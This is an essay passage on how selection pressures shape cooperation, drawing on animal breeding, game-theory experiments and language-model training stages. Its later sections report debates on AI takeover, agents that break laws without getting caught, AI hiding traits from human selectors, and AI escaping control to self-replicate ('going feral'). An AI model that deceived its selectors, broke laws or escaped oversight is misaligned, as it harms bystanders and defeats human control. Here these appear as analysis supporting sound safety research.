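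To test whether intelligence affects cooperation, an experiment has to change intelligence and nothing else that affects cooperation. This is difficult with living animals, and selective breeding is the closest anyone has come.

### Guppies bred for brain size

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred these small tropical fish for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. Nobody can weigh the brain of a live guppy, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure:

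1. Start with three separate populations of 75 pairs.
2. Score each parent by how far its brain weight is above or below the weight expected for its length, and add the two parents' scores.
3. In each population, start a large-brained line from the offspring of the top 25% of pairs and a small-brained line from the offspring of the bottom 25%.
4. In later generations, breed from the offspring of the 30 highest-scoring pairs in the large-brained line and the 30 lowest-scoring pairs in the small-brained line.

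Using three lines of each kind guards against mistaking a chance difference between two lines for an effect of brain size. In early tests, the large-brained fish had relative brain sizes 9% larger than those of the small-brained fish. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the gap was 15.4% and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%.

After two generations, Kotrschal and colleagues trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols on it. They then removed the food and recorded which card each fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better (p = 0.006). *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males were also faster to learn the way through a maze to a female.

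The biologists Healy and Rowe objected that the small-brained females might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or that large-brained fish might prefer one of the cards. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that every fish ate daily during training, since the fish got no other food, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference. Their evidence on appetite is less convincing. They cite a test in which 24 females received unfamiliar pellets and brain size made no significant difference to how often they ate. A later paper describes what appears to be the same test with males included, in which the large-brained fish were significantly less likely to eat. That is the opposite of what Healy and Rowe suspected, but it shows that a null result from 24 fish is weak evidence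 that appetite doesn't differ.

Larger brains did not improve every kind of learning. In a test where the fish had to keep relearning which option brought food, brain size did not predict the strategies used by 96 females from the seventh generation.

The later paper, *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014), is mainly about exploration. The researchers put 72 guppies, one at a time, in a bare round arena for 15 minutes. Frightened guppies swim fast and straight along the wall, so the researchers treated turning as a sign of exploration. With each doubling of the time in the arena, large-brained fish turned about 28% more per centimetre and small-brained fish about 21% more, based on the published coefficients. Large-brained females, but not males, also spent more time in the exposed centre. When confined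 in a small beaker, large-brained fish of both sexes released less of the stress hormone cortisol.

This is experimental evidence that breeding for larger brains increases exploration, but it is weaker than the p-values (below 0.0001) make it look. They are so low partly because the analysis used nearly 3,000 readings from only 72 fish in six lines. The arena also contained nothing to discover, and the large-brained fish showed no extra interest when there was something new to investigate. They were slower to accept the unfamiliar pellets, which Kotrschal and colleagues attribute to stronger feeding routines, although wariness of new food would explain it equally well. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports no difference by brain size in how the fish responded to a novel object. Together, these results are better explained by large-brained fish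 calming down faster in a strange place than by their being more curious.

There is even less evidence on cooperation. The closest comes from predator inspection, in which fish approach a predator to assess it and companions may share the risk. Large-brained females inspected less often than small-brained females. They went closer when in shoals of four, but not when alone or in pairs. They may have been better at judging when numbers made it safe, and nothing suggests that they took risks for one another's benefit. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports a related experiment, which selected for the size of the front part of the brain and found no effect on how shoals moved together.

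The breeding also changed other traits. Large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and large-brained males had more developed sexual traits. A smaller gut could plausibly affect hunger, and hunger could affect boldness, so even this experiment doesn't establish that intelligence caused every change in behaviour. It also involved only one species and a modest difference in brain size. A difference as large as that between a monkey and an ape could have a much greater effect.

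### Foxes bred for tameness

Soviet fox breeders, by contrast, selected for a social trait and ignored problem-solving. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev, working with Lyudmila Trut, took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. They bred only the foxes that greeted people with friendly behaviour, such as whining and tail-wagging. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, these were about 5% of males and 20% of females in each generation. *Human Social Evolution* recounts that most of the original foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear or aggression, and that several generations later their descendants sought out human contact.

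In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues tested whether young foxes from the tame line could find hidden food by following a person's pointing and gaze. The foxes did about as well as dog puppies and better than foxes from an unselected line. Selection for tameness had therefore improved performance on a test of social understanding, though nobody had bred the foxes for this skill. One explanation is that a fox with no fear of people pays more attention to what they do, which would make this another case of temperament affecting a cognitive score. Animals can also acquire the skill without domestication. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that some dolphins and seals seem to understand human signals, mostly those that have had long and intensive contact with people.

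The foxes show that friendliness can increase rapidly without selection for intelligence. Domesticated animals, which are friendlier than their wild relatives, also tend to have smaller brains. However, nobody held the foxes' intelligence fixed, and being friendly towards humans isn't the same as making a sacrifice to help a partner.

Later critics have questioned how much of the change the experiment produced. The farm foxes had ancestors on Prince Edward Island in Canada, as *Fear and Foxes* explains, and fur farmers had bred them in captivity for about 50 years before Belyaev began. *Being a Dog* adds that this stock had already been selected for docility. Belyaev was therefore continuing a process already under way, and a wild population might have responded more slowly. The criticism is more damaging to the further claim that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears, curly tails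 and white spots. The 2023 paper *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a different explanation for such changes.

*The domestication of the larynx* defends the experiment partly by noting that researchers have repeated it with wild-caught rats, and that selecting only for tameness again changed the animals' behaviour and physiology. This replication answers the objection about the founders better than any reanalysis of the foxes could. But the paper also lists tail-wagging among the foxes' unselected changes, although the breeders chose foxes partly for wagging their tails.

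### Neural networks in repeated dilemmas

Group life might favour the evolution of intelligence, rather than intelligence favouring group life. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested whether this could happen by simulating populations of 50 small neural networks that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each of the others. Some populations played the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator loses by cooperating and only its partner benefits. Others played the snowdrift game, in which both partners share the benefit, so cooperating alone is better than having nobody cooperate.

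| Payoff to a player that | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| defects while its partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| cooperates with a cooperating partner | 6 | 5 |
| defects against a defecting partner | 2 | 1 |
| cooperates while its partner defects | 1 | 2 |

Each network took in both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten nodes for computation and ten for memory. A network with none of these either always cooperated or always defected. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of nodes. A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its nodes, and fitter networks left more offspring. Mutations added or removed nodes and altered their connections. The researchers ran ten populations for each game, all for 50,000 generations.

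Selection favoured larger networks most strongly when cooperation was rising above the level expected from a single encounter, which was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23% in the snowdrift game. Telling partners apart is most useful when some will return cooperation and others won't. Once many networks responded to their partners' behaviour, a network could also gain by outwitting its partners, for example by cooperating at first and then defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, this arms race among reciprocators started only when at least half of all choices were cooperative.

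In this simulation, the opportunity to cooperate produced intelligence, but greater intelligence did not make populations reliably more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game, the correlation was 0.009, which is statistically significant only because the simulation generated so much data. In both games, cooperation varied more in populations with larger networks. These populations reached higher peaks of cooperation, but they also went through cycles. Reciprocators made cooperation common, which let simple networks that always cooperated do well while avoiding the penalty for extra nodes. Defectors then exploited the simple networks.

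Network size and cooperation evolved together, so the negative correlation doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence. Isolating it would require fixing the size of the networks and letting only their connections evolve. The model also leaves out kinship. McNally and colleagues suggest that high relatedness would favour unconditional cooperation and so remove the need for larger brains, which would fit the ants and bees.

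Another kind of intelligence, the ability to infer what others want and believe, can be more favourable to cooperation. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that makes these inferences about its partners and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. In simulations, this agent led cooperation to emerge. But its designers had given it the policy of cooperating with similar agents, so its ability to read others helped that policy succeed but did not create it.

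### People sorted by intelligence

Experimenters cannot breed people for intelligence, but they can group people by it. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) did so with university students in Britain in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a working paper published in a journal in 2019. The experiment had 792 participants across all its versions. In the main version, participants took a reasoning test and returned two days later to play in a session with people who had similar scores. The researchers did not tell them how they had been sorted, and almost nobody guessed.

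Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner. Each got 48 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. When the game ended, everyone got a new partner, and this continued for 45 minutes.

The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. Cooperation then climbed to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring one.

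Proto and colleagues trace much of the gap to low-scoring players' greater tendency to defect immediately after both partners had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points at once but put cooperation in the rest of the game at risk. The researchers compare this to goal neglect, in which a person knows a rule but fails to apply it. Small differences in the rate of such lapses add up over several rounds. To use invented figures, if each partner has a 2% chance of lapsing in each round, a pair has an 89% chance of getting through three more rounds without a lapse. If each partner's chance is 10%, this falls to 53%.

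High-scoring players did not seem kinder. They were no more likely to cooperate in the first round or to say afterwards that cooperating felt right, and if anything they punished defectors more. When the researchers grouped people by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but this advantage mostly faded. Intelligence affected whether people kept cooperating.

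The other games test this explanation. In the stag hunt, two players earn 48 each if both go for the stag, and anyone who goes for a hare gets 25 regardless, so a player never gains by abandoning a successful agreement. In the battle of the sexes, the players have to choose different actions, which gives one 48 and the other 25. The fair solution is to take turns. A modified version adds a compromise worth 48 to each, but a player who breaks it gets 52 and leaves the other with 12.

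| Game | Chance of another round | Immediate gain from breaking the agreement | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 75% | 2 points | Large |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 75% | 4 points | High scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | 75% | None | None |
| Battle of the sexes | 75% | None | None in coordination or earnings |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 2 points | None, apart from one session |

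Intelligence mattered little in games with no temptation to resist, though play in the battle of the sexes did differ by score. High scorers took turns more often, by over 10 percentage points, while low scorers were more likely to repeat the same unequal outcome.

The last row needs a different explanation, because the temptation is the same 2 points. The chance of another round changes how many partners must reciprocate for cooperation to be the better choice. With a 75% chance, a game lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner who reciprocates, cooperating throughout earns 4 × 48 = 192 points and defecting throughout earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125, so cooperating earns 67 points more. Against a partner who always defects, a reciprocator loses 25 − 12 = 13 points in the first round. Reciprocating is the better choice if more than 13/(67 + 13), or 16%, of partners reciprocate. With a 50% chance,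 a game lasts two rounds on average. The gain shrinks to 96 − 75 = 21 points while the possible loss is still 13, so more than 38% of partners have to reciprocate.

In the longer games, Proto and colleagues estimate that 44% of the low-scoring group were still always defecting at the end, although reciprocating would have earned them 28% more. In the shorter games, 77% of them always defected, which was their most profitable choice given how the others were playing. High scorers had learned to cooperate where it clearly earned them more, but in three of their four sessions of the shorter game, cooperation stayed flat or declined.

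Faster players completed more rounds in 45 minutes, but practice doesn't explain the whole gap. After equal numbers of rounds of the longer game, an estimated 21% of the high-scoring group always defected, compared with 43% of the low-scoring group.

The experiment sorted people by intelligence but did not change it, so high scorers may differ in other ways that the researchers did not measure. All the participants were students playing for small sums. The experiment did vary whether people played with others who had similar scores. In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose over time among both. A follow-up, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), found more cooperation overall in mixed groups than in separated ones. Mixing raised the earnings of low scorers and lowered those of high scorers.

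Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players were told about each other's intelligence, because the more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. This gives some reason to doubt that very capable machines will cooperate with people, who would be the less able partners.

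### What intelligence can still do directly

These results support the view that intelligence helps people sustain cooperation when it benefits them in the long run. As in the reciprocity model, intelligence gives an agent no reason to cooperate with partners who won't return or can't retaliate.

A more capable AI system could therefore be better at maintaining a profitable arrangement with a partner it expects to meet again, even if nobody trained it to be kind. This prediction is about skill, and it assumes that the system cares about the long-run payoff. The students cared because they were playing for money, but an AI system would have to acquire an equivalent motive through training. Researchers can test directly whether reasoning models behave this way in games.

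The guppy results on curiosity only partly support the argument that better learners have more reason to explore. The large-brained fish settled sooner in a strange place but showed no more interest in new objects or food.

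## Matching selection pressures to training conditions

On the evidence so far, animals tend to help where their own reproduction depends on others, and to explore where they are safe and have time to use what they learn. To use these findings to predict an AI model's behavior, one has to check which of these conditions its training contains. A model trained to predict text learns under very different pressures from one trained by bargaining with other models for reward.

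### Six questions about a selection environment

The table compares two learners on six questions. One is the male convict cichlid, which fed its mate but avoided feeding a rival. The other is a chatbot that a company trains on people's ratings of single replies.

| Question | Male convict cichlid | Chatbot trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| What gets copied or adjusted? | Genes, through offspring | The model's parameters |
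| What counts towards the score? | Surviving offspring | How much a rater likes each reply |
| Who else is present? | A mate, rivals and neighbours | A user, whose words appear in the prompt |
| Does it recognise partners and meet them again? | Yes, it guards young with the same mate for weeks | No, each conversation starts afresh |
| Does its success depend on their welfare? | Yes, it loses offspring if its mate does badly | Only as far as a rater can judge this from the reply |
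| Over what horizon does reward count? | At least until the young are independent | One reply |

Natural selection changes a population because some individuals have more offspring than others. Most AI training instead uses gradient descent, in which a program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would improve the score, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that helps. The model has no offspring or relatives, so it gains nothing from making a sacrifice.

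Developers can, however, build an equivalent of kinship. Suppose two models play a game in which helping lowers the helper's reward by c and raises its partner's by b. If the developer trains each model on its own reward plus s times its partner's, helping changes the helper's score by sb − c. Training therefore favours helping when sb is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule with s in place of relatedness, r.

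Having a model play against a copy of itself does not automatically favour helping. If each copy's update uses only that copy's own reward, helping in a single encounter lowers the helper's reward by c, and training discourages it. Among genetically identical animals (r = 1), selection would favour helping whenever the recipient's benefit, b, is greater than the helper's loss, c. In gradient descent, a benefit to a copy counts only if the developer adds it to the score.

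The developer also controls the conditions for reciprocity. In the earlier model, cooperating was worthwhile when dmw was greater than c/b. In training, w is the chance of another round, m is the AI's access to a record of earlier rounds, and d is the weight the algorithm gives to later rewards. For the chatbot in the table, w is zero because nothing that happens after its reply affects its score, so even a more intelligent chatbot would gain nothing from reciprocity.

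### Which pressures each kind of training contains

The next table shows how the questions apply to three kinds of training. Partner choice is the ability to leave a stingy partner for a better one, which gives everyone a reason to be generous.

| Pressure | Pretraining | Single-agent post-training | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Absent: no other model's success affects the score | Absent: the model has no relatives in training | Possible by design: developers can make agents share rewards |
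| Repeated meetings | Absent: the text does not react to the model | Possible by design: a task can include many exchanges with one simulated user | Possible by design: developers set the number of rounds and what agents remember |
| Partner choice | Absent: nobody can refuse to deal with the model | Possible by design: a simulated user could turn to a rival | Possible by design: agents can have the option to leave |
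| Dependent young | Absent: the model has nobody to look after | Possible by design: reward can depend on how a weaker party fares later | Possible by design: one agent's reward can depend on a weaker agent's survival |
| Lifespan and danger | Absent: the model takes no actions that could harm it | Present in reinforcement learning: tasks end, and mistakes can forfeit the reward | Present: episodes end, and other agents can be a threat |

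Post-training on demonstrations belongs with pretraining here, since the model is again predicting text that someone else wrote. "Possible by design" means only that a developer could include the pressure. For example, a model that tutors schoolchildren gains by being pleasant if its reward is the child's rating at the end of the lesson. Rewarding it for the child's test result a month later would make its success depend on how the child fares, which is closer to a parent's position. Rewarding test results this way is slower and more expensive, so a developer needs a reason to do it.

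The calculation about the new food also applies to curiosity in a trained model, with the length of an episode replacing the animal's remaining life. Even safe food was worth trying only if the animal had more than six days left, so training in five-step episodes would teach a model to ignore it. Unlike the animal, a model can learn from a fatal mistake, because the next episode starts with its updated parameters.

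### Copying the product without the pressure

Pretraining contains none of these five pressures, but a model can still learn cooperative behaviour from predicting text. Evolution and culture have already shaped human behaviour, and people have written a great deal of it down. To predict how a letter of condolence continues, a model has to learn how people console each other, which it can do without experiencing loss itself.

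A model can copy a trait from human writing without any training pressure to maintain it. In cichlids, selection maintains a male's habit of feeding his mate because a male that stops risks losing his offspring. Training on mathematics problems doesn't penalise a model for becoming less considerate, unless its developers check for this and correct it. Human writing also records fraud, feuds and cruelty, so a model learns a range of behaviour, and the prompt and later training determine which parts of it appear. A copied trait may also work by a different mechanism from the original, as with de Waal's different kinds of helping.

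Experiments can test whether a model's cooperation comes from its training text or from its rewards. If it comes from the text, changing the text should change it even when the rewards stay the same. If it comes from the rewards, changing the payoffs or the partners should have more effect. Comparing models after each stage of training is a practical way to begin.

Some people would rather recreate the pressures. *Morality as Cooperation Part I* proposes research on "social AI", in which morality would emerge among many agents that have different goals and cooperate with each other and with humans. The table suggests that agents that meet only other AI systems in training have a reason to cooperate with AI systems, but not necessarily with humans. For the pressure to extend to humans, people (or convincing stand-ins) would have to take part and be able to give or withhold something that affects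 the agents' rewards.

### Was human kindness an accident?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, doubts that training will produce kindness by either route, because he thinks human kindness depended on contingent details of human ancestry. Kind ancestors left more children, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances. But an agent can also win allies by building a reputation for honesty or by making its reasoning easy to inspect.

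Human kindness also has many settings, such as how far to adopt another's goals, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to notice. A mind with different settings might have something in place of kindness that humans would not recognise. An AI that acquired some kindness might also later conclude that kindness was only a means to an end and replace it with something more efficient.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans predicted what others would do by using their own brains as a model, and that imagining another person's pain made them feel some of it themselves. Gradient descent can't take this shortcut, because a network doesn't start with a humanlike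 brain to reuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that humans developed general goodwill because their ancestors were not yet clever enough to solve social problems by explicit reasoning. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they became social might have cared about relatives according to the exact fraction of genes they shared. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think curiosity did not have to take the form it has in humans.

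The animal evidence supports part of this argument. Helping does depend on conditions that most AI training lacks. But it evolved more than once, since marmosets, azure-winged magpies and convict cichlids are only distantly related and all give food to certain companions. These cases don't extend to concern for strangers or other species, which is the kind humans would need from a machine.

The explanation for wincing is less certain. Even mice show emotional contagion, so the basic reaction is probably older than tribal politics. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it may have originated long before primates.

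Their point about gradient descent is correct for the start of pretraining. By the end, the network has learned to continue both "my toe hurts" and "her toe hurts", and it may use much of the same machinery for both. Developers then train that network to act as an assistant, so the assistant could have something like the human shortcut. But representing pain in the same way for oneself and for others doesn't by itself create a motive to relieve it.

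### How much kindness would be enough?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are far too confident that AI will have no kindness at all. He asks whether a powerful AI would devote even a millionth or a trillionth of its resources to what weaker beings want. He argues that humans would collectively devote well over a millionth, and they are our only example of highly intelligent minds. Selection against using so few resources this way would be very weak. Developers also train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to appear kind themselves. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

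Christiano also uses the list of contingencies against Soares, arguing that if human kindness had many separate sources, other minds will probably have some sources of their own. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten possible sources, and another kind of mind has a 50% chance of having each one, independently. If kindness requires all ten, the chance of it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If any one of them is enough for slight kindness, the chance is 99.9%. Soares's argument works only if the sources are more like the first case, and Christiano's only if they are more like the second. Even in the second case, if AI training rarely contains the sources and the chance of each is only 1%, the chance of having at least one is about 10%.

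Soares replies that there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of weaker beings, and that humans would dislike most of them. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because they would probably try to improve a weaker civilisation instead of just granting its wishes. Factory farming also shows how little protection slight concern can give.

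Christiano is right that a list of contingencies cannot justify an estimate close to zero. But the human example is also weak evidence, because humans evolved under all five pressures in the table and a model may train under none of them. His stronger arguments are that models copy human behaviour and that developers deliberately reward kindness.

Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while human ancestors were too limited to replace it with calculation, whereas developers keep training a model as it becomes more capable. He thinks continued training would remove kindness only if kindness lowered the model's score. Kindness will lower the score in some training environments but not others, so a single answer for all AI systems is unlikely to be right.

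### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

Supporters of shard theory object to comparing training with evolution at all. According to this theory, people's values form during their lives, as learning strengthens whatever motives, or "shards", led to reward in particular situations. Human ancestry matters only through the brain it produced. An engineer who understood how that brain learns to care about others could build something similar without repeating human evolution.

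In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope makes a related argument about ability. He argues that the sudden rise of human civilisation is not a good guide to how suddenly AI will become more capable. He points out that a single generation of animals collectively takes many billions of learning steps, while natural selection changes the species' genes only slightly. Learning within a lifetime is a closer match to gradient descent than evolution is, because both take many small steps with one learner.

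In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, matches the genome to the code that programmers write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained model. In his scheme, engineers take the place of evolution.

The contrast between wild and zoo orangutans shows how much an animal's experience during its lifetime can matter, but what it learns still depends on what evolution provided. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a summary of Byrnes's updated work, reports his view that the cortex learns largely from scratch, while all human motives, including prosocial ones, ultimately come from evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this view, a child learns to care about particular people because evolution made certain experiences rewarding.

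Engineers have to choose a machine's rewards, and Byrnes expects them to start with whatever is easy and obvious. So comparing training to a lifetime answers the claim that kindness requires repeating human evolution, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce kindness. Belyaev, after all, needed selective breeding to make his foxes friendly.

Byrnes's scheme also has no category for pretraining on human text, which is neither a genome nor a reward. The closest human equivalent is absorbing culture, but a child does that with evolved drives already in place, whereas a language model absorbs an enormous amount of culture before anyone rewards its behaviour. Neither evolution nor childhood is therefore a reliable guide to what pretraining produces.

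### Selection among finished models

The market for AI models resembles evolution more closely. Companies release many models, customers adopt some and drop others, and developers copy the designs that succeed. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will therefore meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.

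Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans, with or without malice. An AI that takes over a task and leaves many people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it should do better on average, and competitors will feel pressure to use it too. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as it did in ants, but doesn't think AI development offers the right conditions. Reciprocity, for instance, requires partners who can return a benefit, and humans may have little to offer machines that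 surpass them at everything.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complains that Hendrycks relies on verbal argument where evolutionary biologists and economists would use a model. Even a very simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that in each product cycle a reckless agent leaves g copies for every copy that a careful agent leaves, but that people catch and withdraw a fraction q of the reckless copies. Reckless agents gain ground when

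g(1 − q) > 1.

Suppose g is 1.2 and reckless agents start with 1% of the market. If nobody catches them, they reach half the market in about 25 cycles. If people withdraw 10% of them each cycle, they take about 60. If people withdraw more than one in six, their share shrinks. Competition can therefore favour reckless or careful agents, depending on how much of an advantage recklessness gives and how often people detect it.

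In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that people will select against selfishness in AI. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but these conditions don't specify who does the selecting. They argue that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to establish that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They think domestication is a better comparison. Breeders decided which dogs reproduced and often killed those that attacked people, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Similarly, people decided to build and release GPT-5, which GPT-4 did not produce by competing in the wild.

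Competition between companies does not necessarily change this. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers, regulators and courts all penalised accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In the model's terms, g was low and q was high. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its makers understand its workings less well. On the lack of understanding, they reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, although some of their crops turned out to be poisonous.

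Deception is the hardest problem for the domestication argument. A system that understands how people choose between models could hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but selection can also spread a trait that arose for some other reason, provided that the trait is useful and people fail to see it. They quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Dogs do not study their breeders' criteria, so their history offers little guidance on how well people could domesticate a system that does.

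If AI systems escaped human control, copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power, Boudry and Friederich would expect the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts. They call this "going feral". They doubt that selection would be blind if advanced systems planned their own successors, but this is not very reassuring, because the systems might choose successors without regard for human welfare. Hendrycks also argues that people will have less influence over new AI systems once other AI systems develop them.

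Competition of this kind might favour something like curiosity more than kindness. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when agents improve themselves and compete in rich environments, those whose goals lead them to expand their knowledge and keep their options open will have an advantage. It doesn't expect this to make them care about humans. One reader objected that ants are very successful without being very intelligent, and that simple agents that copied themselves quickly could outcompete clever ones. As long as people select the agents, curiosity is even less of an advantage, because most customers want a task finished and have no reason to pay for exploration that doesn't help.

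Applying the six questions also shows a limit to the domestication argument apart from deception. A market selects for what customers will pay for. Customers can return to the same supplier or switch to a rival, and this combination of repeated meetings and partner choice favours systems that treat customers well. People who aren't customers have no such influence. If an agent breaks the law without getting caught, its owner may profit while a stranger is harmed, and the owner will gladly buy the next version. Breeders have likewise produced dogs that are loyal to their owners and dangerous to everyone else. Whether market selection makes AI more cooperative towards outsiders depends on whether laws and liability make buyers take outsiders' losses into account.

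## What each stage of language-model training does to cooperation

Nemotron-Cascade-8B is a language model with about eight billion parameters. Alibaba pretrained the original model on text, and NVIDIA then trained it further in six stages. NVIDIA released a copy, or checkpoint, from each stage, so researchers can test whether the model became more or less cooperative at each step.

### Predicting the next word

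In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage (strictly, every possible next token, which can be part of a word). Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

Suppose that "I found a wallet, so I" continues with "returned" in 70% of the training texts and with "kept" in the other 30%. A model that gives "returned" a probability of q has an average penalty of

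−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.7. The penalty is then 0.61. A model with a rosier view of people, which sets q at 0.9, has a penalty of 0.76. Pretraining therefore rewards an accurate estimate of how often writers are generous, and gives no credit for generosity itself.

It also rewards working out who is writing. If an earlier sentence reveals that the narrator is a thief, "kept" becomes more likely, and an accurate model will lower q. The penalty favours neither kind of writer. When a pretrained model meets a prisoner's dilemma, it predicts how the document containing it would continue, which may depend on whether the document looks like a textbook or a chat between friends.

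### Demonstrations, ratings and checked answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same penalty to example replies that the developer has chosen. If 98% of the examples return the wallet, the best value of q rises to 0.98. The penalty still measures only how well the model imitates the examples. If the examples all show an assistant helping a user, they don't demonstrate what the model should do when it competes with someone for points.

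Training on ratings starts with people comparing two replies and picking the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r, so that the chance of people preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A response that scores two points higher than another has an 88% predicted chance of being the one a rater prefers. The developer then uses these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. Both methods reward responses that raters like, even if those responses only sound considerate.

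When training uses automatically checked results, a program tests the model's answer, for example by running code the model wrote. The program rewards correct answers regardless of their tone, fairness or effects on other people.

These scores don't normally include another player's payoff, so any change they cause in how a model plays a social dilemma is a side effect. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects by having copies of each Nemotron-Cascade checkpoint play one another. The table shows the copies' average cooperation rate across five games. In one-shot decisions, each copy chose once, with no history. In repeated play, the copies played 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

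| Latest stage of training | What improved the score | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting text | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| Demonstrations | Imitating example replies | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| Human ratings | Pleasing the reward model | 56% | 58% | 39% |
| Instruction-following | Obeying explicit constraints on the reply | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 66% | 65% | 54% |
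| Programming | Code that passes tests | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Software repair | Resemblance to a known repair | 62% | 62% | 52% |

In repeated play, cooperation rose most when NVIDIA rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints, which has no obvious connection with sharing. During the last three stages, which aimed at problem-solving, cooperation stayed level or fell slightly. This is evidence that greater ability doesn't produce cooperation by itself, but it is weak because it comes from one model and the skills were narrow.

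Another model in the same study, DeepSeekMath-7B, changed much more. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut its contributions in a public goods game from 36% to 4%. Training not aimed at cooperation can evidently leave it almost unchanged or nearly eliminate it.

### Seven models at three stages

The main comparison in *CoopShift* covers seven open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each appears at three stages, making 21 checkpoints:

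- Base is the pretrained model.
- SFT is the model after training on demonstrations.
- Aligned is the model after a later stage of preference or reward training, such as RLHF or DPO. The label describes the training and is not a finding about the model's values.

In one version of the public goods game, three players each have one point to keep or put into a pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.8 and is split equally among all three, so each contribution returns 0.6 points to each player. If all contribute, each ends up with 1.8 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a player who keeps the point while the other two contribute gets 2.2. The models' prompt gave a 99% chance of another round after each one.

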